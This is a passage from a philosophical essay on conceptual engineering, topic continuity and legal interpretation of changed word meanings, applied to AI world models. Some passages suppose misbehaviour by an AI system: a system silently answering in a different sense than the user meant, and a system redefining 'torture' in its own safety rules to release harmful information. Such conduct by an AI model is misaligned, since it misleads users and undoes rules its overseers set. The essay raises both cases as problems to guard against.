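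Kocurek uses David Lewis's model, in which a topic divides all possible worlds into cells. Two worlds are in the same cell if they agree on everything the topic covers. If the topic is the weather, worlds in the same cell have exactly the same weather. A statement is on topic if, within each cell, it is either true in every world or false in every world. "It is raining" is on topic, but "Aliens have invaded" is not, because two worlds with identical weather can differ in whether aliens have invaded.

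Proposals about words work the same way. If the question is what "planet" should mean, each cell contains the worlds where the word has one definition. "Give 'planet' the 2006 definition" picks out exactly one cell, while a proposal about the phrase "classical planet" cuts across the cells.

| Question under discussion | "Give 'planet' the 2006 definition" | "Call the old group 'classical planets'" |
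|---|---|---|
| What should "planet" mean? | On topic | Off topic |
| What should we call the old group? | Off topic | On topic |
| What should we do about Pluto? | On topic | On topic |

In the last row, proposals can change both the definition and the label without leaving the topic. Kocurek concludes that staying on topic only sometimes requires keeping a concept's function. He therefore disagrees with Steffen Koch, who thinks that topics explain nothing about conceptual engineering and that philosophers should stop worrying about them.

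People can use the same question to ask for facts or for a decision. A child who asks "What is a planet?" for a school worksheet wants to know about planets in the current sense of the word. An astronomer who asks it during a debate about Pluto is inviting colleagues to choose a definition. Kocurek thinks that philosophers' questions are often like the astronomer's, which is why an improved concept can answer them.

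Most queries to a world model are more like the child's. The user wants the probability that a statement is true, and proposing to change the statement's meaning cannot provide it. Suppose the user wants to know whether the fish in the lake are safe to eat, and only mercury could make them unsafe. In Lewis's model, this question puts worlds with high mercury in one cell and worlds with low mercury in the other. "The bacterial count is low" is true in some worlds of each cell and false in others, so it is off topic for this user, although it would be on topic for a swimmer worried about bacteria.

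### How much does a change of subject matter?

Belleri (2021) accepts that conceptual engineers sometimes change the subject but argues that this need not interrupt their inquiry. A semantically conservative inquiry keeps the meanings of its terms fixed. When a scientist counts the fish in a lake, for example, nobody expects a new definition of "fish". A semantically progressive inquiry, such as the debate about "planet", allows meanings to change in pursuit of a better answer. It remains the same inquiry because it still aims to answer the question that began it.

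Belleri recommends saying in the question that a word's meaning may change, as in "Is marriage necessarily between a man and a woman, where the meaning of 'marriage' is open to revision?" The inquirer can then name any change of meaning in the answer. Sometimes replacing the question is better. If researchers revise the meaning of "fish" while investigating whether whales are fish, they may lose track of what they wanted to know, and "Do whales breathe through gills?" is a clearer question.

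Small revisions can still add up. If a system improved its definition of "polluted" every year and each revision took another 2 per cent of a region's lakes off the polluted list, no single change would look important, but after 20 years 40 per cent of the region's lakes would have come off the list. Developers should therefore compare each new definition with the one users started from as well as with last year's.

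In *'You're changing the subject'*, Belleri argues that the accounts based on topics, functions and kinds all fail because people can describe a subject loosely or strictly. A conservative and a progressive who argue about same-sex couples are both discussing marriage in the loose sense. In the strict sense, the conservative is discussing unions between a man and a woman, and the progressive is discussing a wider class. A critic can therefore answer any reformer who points to an unchanged loose subject by pointing to a strict one that has changed. Belleri thinks reformers may dismiss the objection that they have changed the subject until critics specify which sort of subject they mean, but should still prepare for misunderstandings and disrupted research.

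These practical problems matter most for a system that answers queries. The philosopher Viktoria Knoll warned in 2020 that theories of topic continuity can worsen one of them: verbal disputes, which exist only because people use a word differently. If both sides accept a theory that implies they share a topic, they are less likely to notice that their dispute is verbal.

David Chalmers has suggested checking for such disputes by dropping the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Suppose the prisoner's pain was severe but below the memorandum's level. Without the word "torture", people who follow the UN definition and people who follow the US one can agree on everything that happened in the cell. They may still disagree about which treatment the law should forbid. That is worth arguing about, but more evidence about the prisoner will not settle it. A world model could run the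 same check by restating a disputed claim without the disputed word and comparing the probabilities.

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, ask what philosophers ought to mean by "topic continuity". They think people reasonably care about three kinds. Communicative continuity holds if speakers avoid misunderstandings and verbal disputes and can still report what earlier speakers said. Representational continuity holds if a word keeps enough of its content and lets people go on discussing what mattered to them. Inferential continuity holds if people can still draw the conclusions they used to draw from the word. The speakers' interests determine how much each kind counts and how much continuity is enough.

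They give no numbers, but an invented example shows how the same change could preserve the topic in one conversation but not in another. Suppose that lowering the threshold for hypertension scores 0.8 for representation, 0.9 for inference, and 0.3 for communication, because figures based on different thresholds are easy to confuse.

| Conversation | Weights for communication, representation and inference | Overall score | Same topic, if 0.7 is enough? |
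|---|---|---|---|
| Statisticians comparing surveys | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.52 | No |
| Doctors discussing the risk of stroke | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.74 | Yes |

McPherson and Plunkett considered dropping the term and discussing each kind of continuity separately, but kept it because it helps people in a conversation agree on priorities. A system has less reason to combine them. Learning that the threshold has changed would help the statisticians more than learning that the topic scores 0.52.

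*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) sets out an objection that goes deeper than Strawson's: even if reformers have not changed the subject, they may not have solved the original problem. The paper proposes a reply for philosophers, but the objection is plainly right for some factual queries. For example, lowering the threshold for hypertension can make a false claim about its prevalence true, even though people using either threshold are discussing high blood pressure. A system therefore cannot justify using the new meaning just by showing that the subject is the same.

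### Silent substitution

A silent substitution occurs when a system answers in a different sense from the user's without telling them. It can mislead even if the new concept is better by all of Carnap's criteria, because the user will interpret the answer in the old sense. Like a change of threshold, it can also create a false trend, for example if the system switches to the bacterial definition between two annual surveys of the region's lakes.

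Always keeping to the user's terms would also be a mistake, since some terms rest on a false assumption. Belleri's example is "Is phlogiston toxic?" The system should explain that there is no such substance, because a low probability on its own would suggest that phlogiston exists and is safe.

The system can usually answer in the user's sense first and then in the improved sense. For the lake, it could report a probability of 0.97 that the water is polluted in the ordinary sense, because mercury has made the fish unsafe to eat, and add that the bacterial count is well below the limit for swimming. For "Are all women subordinated?", it could summarise the evidence using the ordinary sense of "women" and add that in Haslanger's sense the answer is yes by definition. The second answer is worth including if it differs from the first or if the user is likely to meet the improved sense elsewhere.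 A single probability is enough when every plausible sense gives nearly the same one, as when suitable tests of hardness agree.

This approach requires the system to identify which sense the user means. The user may not have chosen one, and may realise that "polluted" was ambiguous only after seeing an answer that seems wrong.

### Repairing a mismatch

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) studies how people and AI systems could discover and correct such differences. Its main example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text. Both readings fit the request. The person then has to guess what the system misunderstood and write another prompt. The new prompt may fail to fix the mismatch, or may spoil parts of the poster that were already right.

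They call the interpretation that guides a task a conceptual frame, and represent it as a list of eight components:

F = (A, V, v, R, C, O, W, CF)

A is the set of attributes that matter, V the possible values of each attribute, and v the values chosen. R is the relations between them, C the constraints, O the aims, W the importance of each part, and CF the wider way of seeing the task. Comparing two frames part by part shows where a misunderstanding lies. In the lake example, a system that considers only bacteria differs from the user in A, because its list omits mercury. If both included mercury but accepted different amounts, they would differ in the values or the constraints.

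Either side can then make what Subramonyam and colleagues call an alignment move. The user could supply a missing fact ("We plan to eat the fish"), prompt the system to think differently ("Imagine a family that eats them every week") or edit the frame directly ("Add mercury"). The exchange can stop once the remaining differences no longer affect the task, so a system needs to ask only about differences that could change the answer or what the user does with it, not about every vague word.

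Subramonyam and colleagues applied the framework to problems that users had reported with three existing tools. One tool wrote quiz questions from textbooks but had trouble identifying what to focus on. The researchers suggest that the tool could show teachers the criteria it uses to judge importance, such as how often a name appears, and let teachers give more weight to causes and explanations. They present these examples as reinterpretations, not evaluations, so there is no evidence yet that the method saves time or prevents errors.

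They also warn that the displayed frame may not match how the model computes its answer. A system could show a definition of "polluted" that includes mercury and still calculate its answer from bacteria alone. Developers could check for this with cases where the definitions give different answers, such as a lake with few bacteria and a lot of mercury. If the probability that the lake is polluted stays low when they add the mercury, the system is not using the definition it displays.

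### Who may decide that a reformed meaning applies?

Users can adopt any definition they like for their own queries, but their choice does not bind anyone else. McPherson and Plunkett note that a change of meaning may need to come from someone with the right standing, and that perhaps only legislators may make certain changes to legal terms. The International Astronomical Union has standing among astronomers, although many planetary scientists ignored its definition of "planet" for years. No institution has comparable authority over everyday words such as "family" or "woman".

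Some philosophers doubt that anyone can control what a public word means. *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) argues that people create, maintain, contest and police concepts through continuing social labour, and that nobody can redesign a concept from outside this process. A widely used AI system would also be part of the process. If it regularly used a word in a reformed sense, its users might adopt that sense in their own writing, and later versions of the system would learn from that writing. The developers could then cite common usage as support for a meaning their own system had spread.

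Developers therefore have a weaker claim than users or expert bodies to decide that a reformed meaning applies, especially when the word is part of a political dispute. They can offer the reformed meaning, state its source and purpose, and let people accept or reject it.

People who would benefit from a new definition also have a poor claim to impose it. McPherson and Plunkett discuss a speaker who insists on preserving a word's racist implications, and reply that other objections can outweigh topic continuity. The 2002 memorandum on torture raises a related concern, because it advised the government whose interrogators had to obey the law. Its definition was narrower than the UN's and in some respects more exact, but neither fact justified replacing the definition that others relied on.

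The Scientist AI would need protection against the same kind of change in its own safety rules. Suppose its designers tell it to withhold answers that would make torture more likely. If the system adopted the memorandum's definition as an improvement, it could release information that helps people inflict severe pain that falls short of the memorandum's threshold. A revised definition of a word in such a rule should take effect only if the people responsible for the rule approve it.

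## How do courts choose between original and current meaning?

Courts have long had to apply rules whose words have changed meaning since they were written. A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, and a treaty can outlast everyone who negotiated it. Judges have to decide whether a word keeps the meaning it had when the text was adopted or takes the one it has when the dispute arises. They must choose one meaning to settle the case, whereas a world model can give an answer for each.

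### A new meaning or a new case

The US Constitution guarantees each state federal help against "domestic violence". In the 1780s the phrase meant riots and uprisings inside a state. It now usually means violence within a family, but nobody argues that the clause now refers to that. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum uses this example to show that the meaning of a phrase can change while the text stays the same.

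A law can also apply to new cases without any change in the meaning of its words. If a law of 1900 bans the sale of poisons and chemists invent a new poison in 1950, the ban covers it, even though no legislator could have foreseen it. The extension of "poison" has grown, but its intension is the same, so even judges who insist on original meaning can apply the ban to the new substance.

An old word doesn't always cover a new invention. The majority opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) describes a dispute over whether a 1919 law against taking stolen "vehicles" across state lines covered an aeroplane. "Vehicle" could literally mean anything that carries people or goods by land, water or air. But the justices decided in 1931 that the law did not cover the aeroplane, because in everyday speech the word had meant something that moves on land.

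### "Contracts of employment" in 1925

The US Supreme Court decided *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019) on the basis of a change in meaning. Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for New Prime, which classed him as an independent contractor, not an employee. He sued the company for paying less than the minimum wage. His contract required all disputes to go to a private arbitrator, and New Prime asked the courts to enforce that term under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. But the Act exempts the "contracts of employment" of workers engaged in interstate commerce.

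Many lawyers today would take "contract of employment" to cover only employees. All eight justices who heard the case agreed that in 1925 it usually meant any agreement to perform work, so Oliveira's contract was exempt and he did not have to go to arbitration. Dictionaries of the period treated "employment" roughly as a synonym for "work", and judges and legislators had used "contract of employment" for agreements with lawyers and other independent contractors. Congress had also written "workers" in the exemption rather than "employees". New Prime found a few early sources that used the phrase only for employees, but the justices thought these were ahead of most usage at the time.

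### Arguments for original meaning

Solum's fixation thesis holds that a legal text gets its meaning when people write and adopt it, and later changes in usage don't alter what it communicated. This is hard to dispute as an account of communication, but it doesn't establish how judges should decide cases. Someone could agree about what "contracts of employment" meant in 1925 and still think that courts should now apply the phrase differently. Solum therefore defends a separate constraint principle, which requires courts to follow the original meaning. That principle needs a political argument to support it.

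One such argument is about the lawmaker's authority. The justices in New Prime warned that judges who gave old words new meanings would in effect be amending laws without a vote in Congress. The best reply is that lawmakers sometimes want the content of their words to develop. In a separate opinion agreeing with the decision, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that Congress had intended "restraint of trade", in a nineteenth-century law against monopolies, to change in content over time, so a judge who applied it only to the practices of that era would be defying Congress.

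Another argument for original meaning is that people need fair notice of the law. This argument is strongest when courts have applied the original meaning consistently for years, because people rely on settled meaning. It is weaker otherwise, because people read laws in the language of their own time. A company that looked up "employment" in a leading law dictionary of 2014 would have found "the relationship between master and servant", and would have needed historical research to discover the broader meaning. Lower courts had also disagreed about the exemption, so there was no settled meaning to rely on.

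### Two readings of the same year's words

Agreeing on which date's meaning to use does not always settle a case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss anyone "because of" their sex. In Bostock, two gay men and a transgender woman argued that their employers broke this law by dismissing them for being gay or transgender. The Court ruled in their favour, six to three.

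Justice Neil Gorsuch, for the majority, and Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, both relied on what the law meant in 1964. Gorsuch accepted, for the sake of argument, the employers' claim that "sex" referred only to biological distinctions between male and female. They disagreed about what counts as dismissing someone *because of* sex.

Gorsuch used a standard legal test of causation, in which a court imagines one fact changed and considers whether the outcome would have been different. If an employer dismisses a man who is attracted to men but would have kept a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex made a difference. The employers objected that this comparison also changes the employee's sexual orientation.

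| Employee compared with a man attracted to men | What stays the same | Would the employer have kept the employee? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman attracted to men | The sex the employee is attracted to | Yes |
| A woman attracted to women | Sexual orientation | No |

Gorsuch replied that sex need not be the only cause, and that an employer who fires both gay men and lesbians breaks the law twice. Alito answered that an employer could reject every gay applicant without knowing the sex of any of them. OnLabor's *Opinion Summary* describes a separate dissent in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that, in ordinary speech, people would say the two men were fired for being gay, not for being men.

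Alito also argued that hardly any Americans in 1964 would have thought the law covered sexual orientation. The majority distinguished what the words meant from how people expected courts to apply them. Few people in 1964 would have expected the law to protect men from sexual harassment by other men, but the Court had already ruled that it did.

The majority's distinction is sound, because people can understand a rule without seeing everything that follows from it. But an imagined survey is still relevant. If most speakers rejected an application even after hearing the argument for it, that would be evidence that the whole phrase had a narrower meaning than its separate words suggest. *Text Is Not Enough*, a law review essay, points out that all three opinions claim to follow the text, and argues that the meaning of the words alone cannot resolve such a case. A 1964 dictionary's definition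 of "sex" does not determine which row of the table is the right comparison.

### Statutes that are "always speaking"

The best argument for letting a text's meaning change is that some texts have to last for generations, use general terms and apply to conditions nobody could have foreseen. British judges express part of this idea by calling statutes "always speaking". Matrix Chambers' *Supreme Court decides that digital newspapers are not newspapers for VAT purposes* explains that judges take account of changes since a statute became law, including unforeseeable ones.

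The usual starting point is the House of Lords' *Royal College of Nursing v. Department of Health and Social Security* (1981). The Abortion Act of 1967 made an abortion lawful under certain conditions if the pregnancy "is terminated by a registered medical practitioner". Doctors then performed abortions surgically. In 1971 researchers reported a method that uses a drug to induce contractions and takes 18 hours on average. A doctor inserts the tube for the drug, but nurses can start the flow and adjust it. The nurses' professional body asked whether this was legal.

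Lord Wilberforce wrote that judges may apply an Act to new facts if they are the same kind of facts that Parliament dealt with, or if the Act has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. He thought judges should be more reluctant if the Act is restrictive or if the new facts differ "in kind or dimension", and that they may not guess what Parliament would have done. In this case, he concluded that the Act did not cover the new method, because it gave nurses a role that Parliament had never considered.

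Lord Diplock thought that Parliament wanted skilled treatment in hygienic conditions and expected hospital staff to work as a team. In his view, a doctor terminates a pregnancy by prescribing the treatment and remaining in charge of it throughout. The Lords decided the case this way by three votes to two, although five of the nine judges who considered the question, counting the lower courts, thought the practice unlawful. The decision did not depend on the word "terminated" having changed its meaning since 1967.

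Although Wilberforce was on the losing side, later judges adopted his test. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Statutory interpretation*, the UK Supreme Court started from it when discussing the principle in *News Corp v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2023). Britain charges no value added tax on "newspapers", and the publisher of *The Times* argued that this included its digital editions from 2010 to 2016. A tribunal had found that readers considered them fundamentally the same as the printed ones. The exemption's purpose, to promote literacy and informed debate, applied to both.

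The publisher still lost because European law, which then governed the tax, required judges to read exemptions strictly and did not allow countries to add new ones after 1975. The British government extended the exemption to digital newspapers in 2020. Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but thought the "always speaking" principle was too general. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, he would simply ask whether a new invention falls within the meaning of the statute's words.

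The best reply to the argument from changed conditions is that a word's fixed meaning can cover new inventions, so the need to deal with them does not show that judges should change the meaning. When the old meaning doesn't cover a new case, the legislature can amend the law.

In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court interpreted "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010. Under a 2004 law, a transgender person can obtain a certificate that changes their legal gender for many purposes. The judges had to decide whether it also changes their sex under the 2010 Act. Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court rules on the definition of ‘sex’ under the Equality Act* (2025) reports that they concluded "sex" in the Act means sex at birth, which a certificate doesn't change.

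The judges reached this result by looking for the reading of "woman" that made the Act's provisions work together, including those on pregnancy and single-sex services. Both readings were available when Parliament passed the Act, and the judges did not base their choice on comparing how the public used the word in 2010 and in 2025. They considered how each reading would affect different groups, and noted that the Act separately protects transgender people against discrimination for gender reassignment. They also made clear that they were deciding only what "woman" means in the Act.

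### "Comercio" on the San Juan River

The International Court of Justice (2009) went further and applied a word's present meaning to an 1858 treaty between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. Under the treaty, the San Juan River belonged to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica had a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". The two countries later disagreed about whether Costa Rican boats could carry tourists.

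Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would cover only goods, while Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". *Objetos* can mean either physical objects or purposes. The judges chose "purposes", relying on the surrounding text and on evidence from the period. The words that follow, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", make sense only after "purposes of commerce". A peace treaty that the two countries signed in 1857 but never ratified had used a different phrase, *artículos de comercio*, for goods. In 1887 both countries had also submitted English translations that read "for the purposes of commerce".

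For *comercio* the judges took the opposite approach. Nicaragua admitted that boats were already carrying passengers on the river at a profit in 1858, but said that people then used "commerce" only for trade in goods. The judges replied that the present meaning applied even if this was true. They held that when a treaty with no end date uses a generic term such as *comercio*, courts should generally presume that the parties knew the term's meaning might change and intended the treaty to follow the change. Costa Rica could therefore carry paying passengers, including tourists, but this right did not cover its government's boats on official business.

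On this view, following the present meaning respects the original intention. *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011) notes that lawyers had associated evolving interpretation particularly with human rights treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights. The presumption is weak because the judges cited no evidence that the negotiators of 1858 had considered that the meaning of *comercio* might change. A defender can reply that people who grant a perpetual right in general words take the risk that the meaning of those words will change, whether or not they think about it.

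The same court had kept to original meanings in other cases. One concerned an 1890 agreement between Britain and Germany that set a boundary along the "centre of the main channel" of a river. If the boundary followed the current meaning of that phrase, a change in how geographers used it could move territory from one country to another.

### What makes courts choose one reading

These decisions suggest five factors, though no court has given a formula for combining them.

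| Factor | Favours the original meaning | Favours the current meaning or a wider application |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Specific or technical, such as "centre of the main channel" | Generic, such as "commerce" |
| Intended duration | The lawmakers tied the rule to a particular date | The rule has no end date |
| Purpose | To allow a narrow exception | A general aim that the older reading would defeat |
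| Reliance | People have planned around the older meaning | People have long acted on the newer one |
| Power to amend | A legislature can readily change the text | Change requires the consent of rival parties |

The factors can conflict. The 1890 boundary was as permanent as Costa Rica's right to use the river, but its wording was much more specific. In News Corp, the purpose of the exemption supported including digital newspapers, but the strict European rules outweighed it. Judges can also agree that a factor matters but describe it differently, as Wilberforce and Diplock did with the purpose of the Abortion Act.

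### Evidence of what words meant

Judges most often consult dictionaries from the period, but dictionaries list possible senses without showing which one fits a given sentence. Some judges therefore search large collections of text. In 1998 the US Supreme Court considered whether someone who keeps a gun in a car "carries" it. Justice Stephen Breyer searched newspaper databases for sentences that mentioned carrying, vehicles and weapons, and estimated that perhaps more than a third used "carry" for guns kept in a car.

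Choosing the most frequent use and ignoring the rest would be a mistake. Suppose a researcher finds 20 independent examples of "contract of employment" from the 1920s, of which 17 concern employees and three concern independent contractors. If the phrase excluded contractors, perhaps 1 per cent of examples would mention them by mistake. If it included them, perhaps 20 per cent would. Together, the 20 examples then raise the odds of the broad meaning over the narrow one more than 200-fold, although the narrow use is far more common. The justices in New Prime reasoned similarly when they said that examples about employees could not show that the phrase excluded everyone else.

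The legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested dictionaries and text collections as evidence of ordinary meaning in experiments published in 2020. People who judged by a dictionary definition tended to count more borderline things as vehicles, for example, than people who judged by data from text collections. The choice of source can therefore affect the verdict even when everyone wants the ordinary meaning.

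In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that language models could provide further evidence. He asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline in the ground was "landscaping", a word in an insurance policy. In a later case he asked each of three models the same question ten times and found that the answers varied only slightly. But repeating a question shows only how much the answers vary by chance, and a model can give the same answer ten times and a different one when the user rephrases the question.

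In 2025, Jonathan Choi reported that language models' legal interpretations depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer. The same year, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion, and that models' judgements agreed only weakly or moderately with people's. Newer models may be more consistent, but that would not show that they interpret words as ordinary speakers do.

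A model trained on recent text is also the wrong source for what a phrase meant in 1925. Talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931, would be a better source for New Prime, though some later knowledge leaked into its training data. The case would also be a good test of whether such models capture historical usage. If they do, talkie should apply "contract of employment" to independent contractors more readily than its counterpart trained on modern text does.

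### From statutes to factual queries

Courts' reasons apply only partly to a world model, because some concern what a text communicated and others concern who has the right to make rules. The fixation thesis applies to any older text. If an astronomer called Pluto a planet in 1950, a system needs the 1950 meaning of "planet" to work out what the astronomer claimed. The constraint principle does not apply in the same way, because the astronomer had no authority over how anyone should use the word today.

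A query's wording and purpose help show what the user means. A technical phrase suggests a fixed definition, while a general word leaves more room for new cases. Duration matters less when the system answers a question the same day the user asks it. Reliance matters when people compare answers over time, as they do with figures for hypertension prevalence.

Courts and AI systems differ most in how easily the words they interpret can be amended. A legislature may take years to correct a statute, which is one reason for judges to stretch an old word to fit a new case. A user can rephrase a query in seconds, so a system has much less reason to stretch the user's words and can ask what the user means. An old claim's author usually cannot revise it, but nobody has to obey the claim, so the system can keep its original meaning and ask a separate question in modern terms.

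Courts can also make a legal statement true by ruling on it, whereas a world model cannot make a factual statement true by answering a query. Most of the judges who considered the nurses' role thought it unlawful, but the Lords' ruling settled that it was lawful. A system that adopts one reading of "polluted" does not change what the word means or what is in the lake. Judges may weigh the effects of rival readings because their rulings change how people must act, but a world model should not choose a reading because the answer would have better effects. For a factual query, effects matter only as evidence of meaning, for example when one reading would make the question pointless.

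If Dominic Oliveira was an independent contractor, the statement "Dominic Oliveira had a contract of employment with New Prime" is false in the sense many lawyers now give the phrase "contract of employment", but true in the sense that governs the Arbitration Act. A system asked about his rights under the Act should use the 1925 meaning, because the Supreme Court has ruled that it applies, but a system counting how many drivers are employees today should use the current meaning.

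The comparison with statutes is closest for the safety rules of a system such as the Scientist AI, because these rules also have authors, a purpose and people who rely on them, and may remain in force for years. A rule against helping anyone make "chemical weapons" should cover a chemical weapon invented after the rule was written, because the new weapon fits the phrase's original meaning. If people later began to use the phrase only for weapons named in a particular treaty, the rule should keep its original, broader meaning.

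## Can a present answer allow for future changes of meaning?

Words will keep changing meaning after a system answers a question. The International Astronomical Union next meets in 2027 and could revise its definition of "planet", so someone who asks about Pluto might want to know several different things. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Question | What would change the answer | Probability |
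|---|---|---|
| Is Pluto a planet as astronomers now define the word? | Discoveries about Pluto and its neighbours | 2% |
| Will astronomers call Pluto a planet in 2050? | Votes, campaigns and habits of writing, as well as discoveries | 21% |
| Does Pluto belong with the planets in the best classification astronomers will ever find? | Evidence about which grouping explains the most | Hard to estimate |

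The three questions need separate probabilities. If the union made Pluto a planet again next year, the figure for 2050 should rise sharply. The figure for the present definition should stay at 2 per cent, because Pluto's orbit would be as crowded as before. The estimate for the best classification should change only to the extent that the astronomers had good reasons for their vote.

The 21 per cent is an average over the meanings that "planet" might have in 2050:

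P(yes) = Σ P(m) × P(yes | m)

Here m is a possible meaning, and "yes" means that Pluto counts as a planet in 2050. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that astronomers keep the current definition, under which Pluto has a 2 per cent chance of qualifying, and a 20 per cent chance that they adopt a geophysical definition, under which it has a 99 per cent chance. The probability of "yes" is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.214.

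A user can settle the weights for an ambiguous query by explaining what they meant, but the weights here describe what astronomers will do, which the user doesn't know either. If a student asked about the present definition and the system answered 21 per cent, it would overstate the probability tenfold. Developers could cause this mistake by scoring answers against later textbooks, because the system would then score best by predicting the definition in those textbooks.

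The weights are also hard to justify. According to Metzger and colleagues' dates, astronomers have changed what counts as a planet about four times since 1543. At that rate, the chance of at least one more change by 2050 is about 18 per cent. But three of the changes came after 1900, and using the rate since then puts the chance at 44 per cent. Neither figure helps predict what the new meaning would be.

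### Temporal externalism

Some philosophers, known as temporal externalists, think that later developments in how people use a word help to fix what it means now. In Jackman's reading of "Grant's zebra", for example, naturalists' later explorations helped determine what the name meant in 1820.

Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, discusses a more familiar word, "gold". Before modern chemistry, platinum passed the standard tests for gold. When chemists learned to tell the two metals apart in the eighteenth century, very little of the supposed gold was platinum, so they treated platinum as a different metal that people had mistaken for gold. Prospectors found large deposits of platinum in South Africa in the 1920s. If that platinum had entered circulation before modern chemistry, people might have counted both metals as kinds of gold, just as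 they count two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, as jade. Even so, we take a seventeenth-century merchant who wrote "gold" to have meant only gold.

Jackman's 1999 paper limits the effect of later use to "accessible equilibria". An equilibrium is a consistent way of using a word, and it is accessible if it keeps enough of what speakers firmly believe and no rival keeps significantly more. A word keeps its meaning if later speakers settle on an accessible equilibrium and changes meaning if they settle on anything else, as happened with "girl", which once applied to children of both sexes.

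The meaning of a word is settled at a given time if it would be the same in every possible future. If the future was open in 1820, the meaning of "Grant's zebra" was not yet settled. Jackman thinks "Grant's zebra has striped feet" was nevertheless true in 1820, given how the term's history turned out. On Field's account of partial reference, the sentence would have been neither true nor false. Jackman concedes there may be no conclusive reason to prefer either account. He keeps partial reference for words whose meaning no future use can fix, such as a name that someone unknowingly uses for both twins.

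The two accounts would give different answers about the Jupiter-sized body that astronomers found orbiting a brown dwarf in 2026. Suppose current usage leaves open whether it is a planet, and a system assigns a 25 per cent probability that astronomers will settle on calling it one, 60 per cent that they will settle on not calling it one, and 15 per cent that they will never agree. A temporal externalist would give "This body is a planet" a probability of 0.25 of being true today and 0.6 of being false. Field would have a degree of belief of 0 in both the statement and its negation, because neither is determinately true today.

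One objection is that if meaning depended on the future, people could not know what they mean. Jackman replies that other widely accepted theories have the same consequence. Kripke made meaning depend on a word's history, and Putnam and the philosopher Tyler Burge made it depend on other speakers, yet few people know all the relevant facts. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts those theories, but it doesn't help a system that has to answer now, because it can't consult future experts the way someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can consult a botanist.

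The other main objection is that meaning should not depend on accidents of history. The philosopher Keith Donnellan called it "outrageously bizarre" to suppose that two communities could be alike in every respect up to now yet mean different things because of what happens later. Jessica Brown argued that people do not defer to future usage and would not even if they could find out about it.

In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman (2005) replies to Brown with an example. If you could see three years ahead and found that scientists no longer called a certain substance a protein, you would probably conclude that it had never been one. He argues that we have reason to defer only to epistemic changes like this one, which people make because of what they have learned, and not to pragmatic changes, such as the brand name "zipper" becoming the ordinary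 word for the fastener.

This answers Brown only in part. The protein case persuades us because a discovery probably lies behind the change, and Jackman writes that we defer to the reasons for a usage, not to the usage itself. Someone who thinks "protein" already has a fixed meaning can therefore reach the same conclusion. Jackman's distinction also doesn't remove the accidents. Naturalists had good reasons for each step in naming zebras, but the outcome still depended on which region they explored first. The 2006 vote on "planet" is hard to classify because a discovery prompted it, but astronomers chose between definitions that both fitted the facts.

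Gary Ebbs objects that unforeseen cases can always arise, so no amount of future use would fix a meaning completely. Jackman answers that speakers' commitment to definite meanings is more like a promise than a prediction. Someone who promises to buy milk commits to making that happen, and speakers similarly commit to settling each doubtful case when it comes up. This may explain why people keep arguing over hard cases, but a promise to settle a case later does not provide an answer now.

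*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that temporal externalism relies on a belief about future linguistic practice without explaining how that belief relates to what happens later. In *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019), Jussi Haukioja defends the view for some natural kind terms. He bases it on speakers' present willingness to let something other than their own judgement decide how a word applies. If he is right, a system would need evidence that speakers treat a particular word this way before using a forecast to interpret it.

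A world model can use evidence about the future without accepting temporal externalism. If it has good reason to expect that biologists will find that sloths are cold-blooded and lay eggs, it should already doubt that sloths are mammals. But if it expects people to start using "Prozac" for any similar drug, it should not change its answer about what a patient is taking today.

### Meanings that nobody has thought of

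The formula for 2050 requires a list of possible meanings, and the list may be incomplete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when the evidence of the time supported those alternatives equally well. He called these unconceived alternatives. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of a parent's body shed particles that passed to the offspring and grew into similar parts. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and offspring might be alike because the same inherited material had shaped both.

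Future definitions can be hard to foresee. When Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909, nobody could have listed the ENCODE researchers' definition as a possible later meaning, because nobody knew that genes consist of DNA. By contrast, an astronomer in 2005 could probably have named both approaches to defining "planet" that competed in 2006.

A forecaster can set aside some probability for unlisted meanings, though philosophers disagree about whether this is always necessary. Suppose the forecaster sets aside 10 per cent and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, giving 72 per cent to the current definition of "planet" and 18 per cent to the geophysical one. The listed meanings then contribute about 19 percentage points to the probability that Pluto will count as a planet in 2050. The unlisted ones could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the answer ranges from about 19 to 29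 per cent.

Somebody may later propose one of the missing meanings. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it assumes a fixed set of propositions. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the problem with a person who wonders what film a cinema is showing. At first the person considers only whether it is French or German, and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. Realising that the dialogue could be easy or difficult splits each of these possibilities in two, which is called refinement. Realising that the film could be a drama adds a new possibility, which is called expansion.

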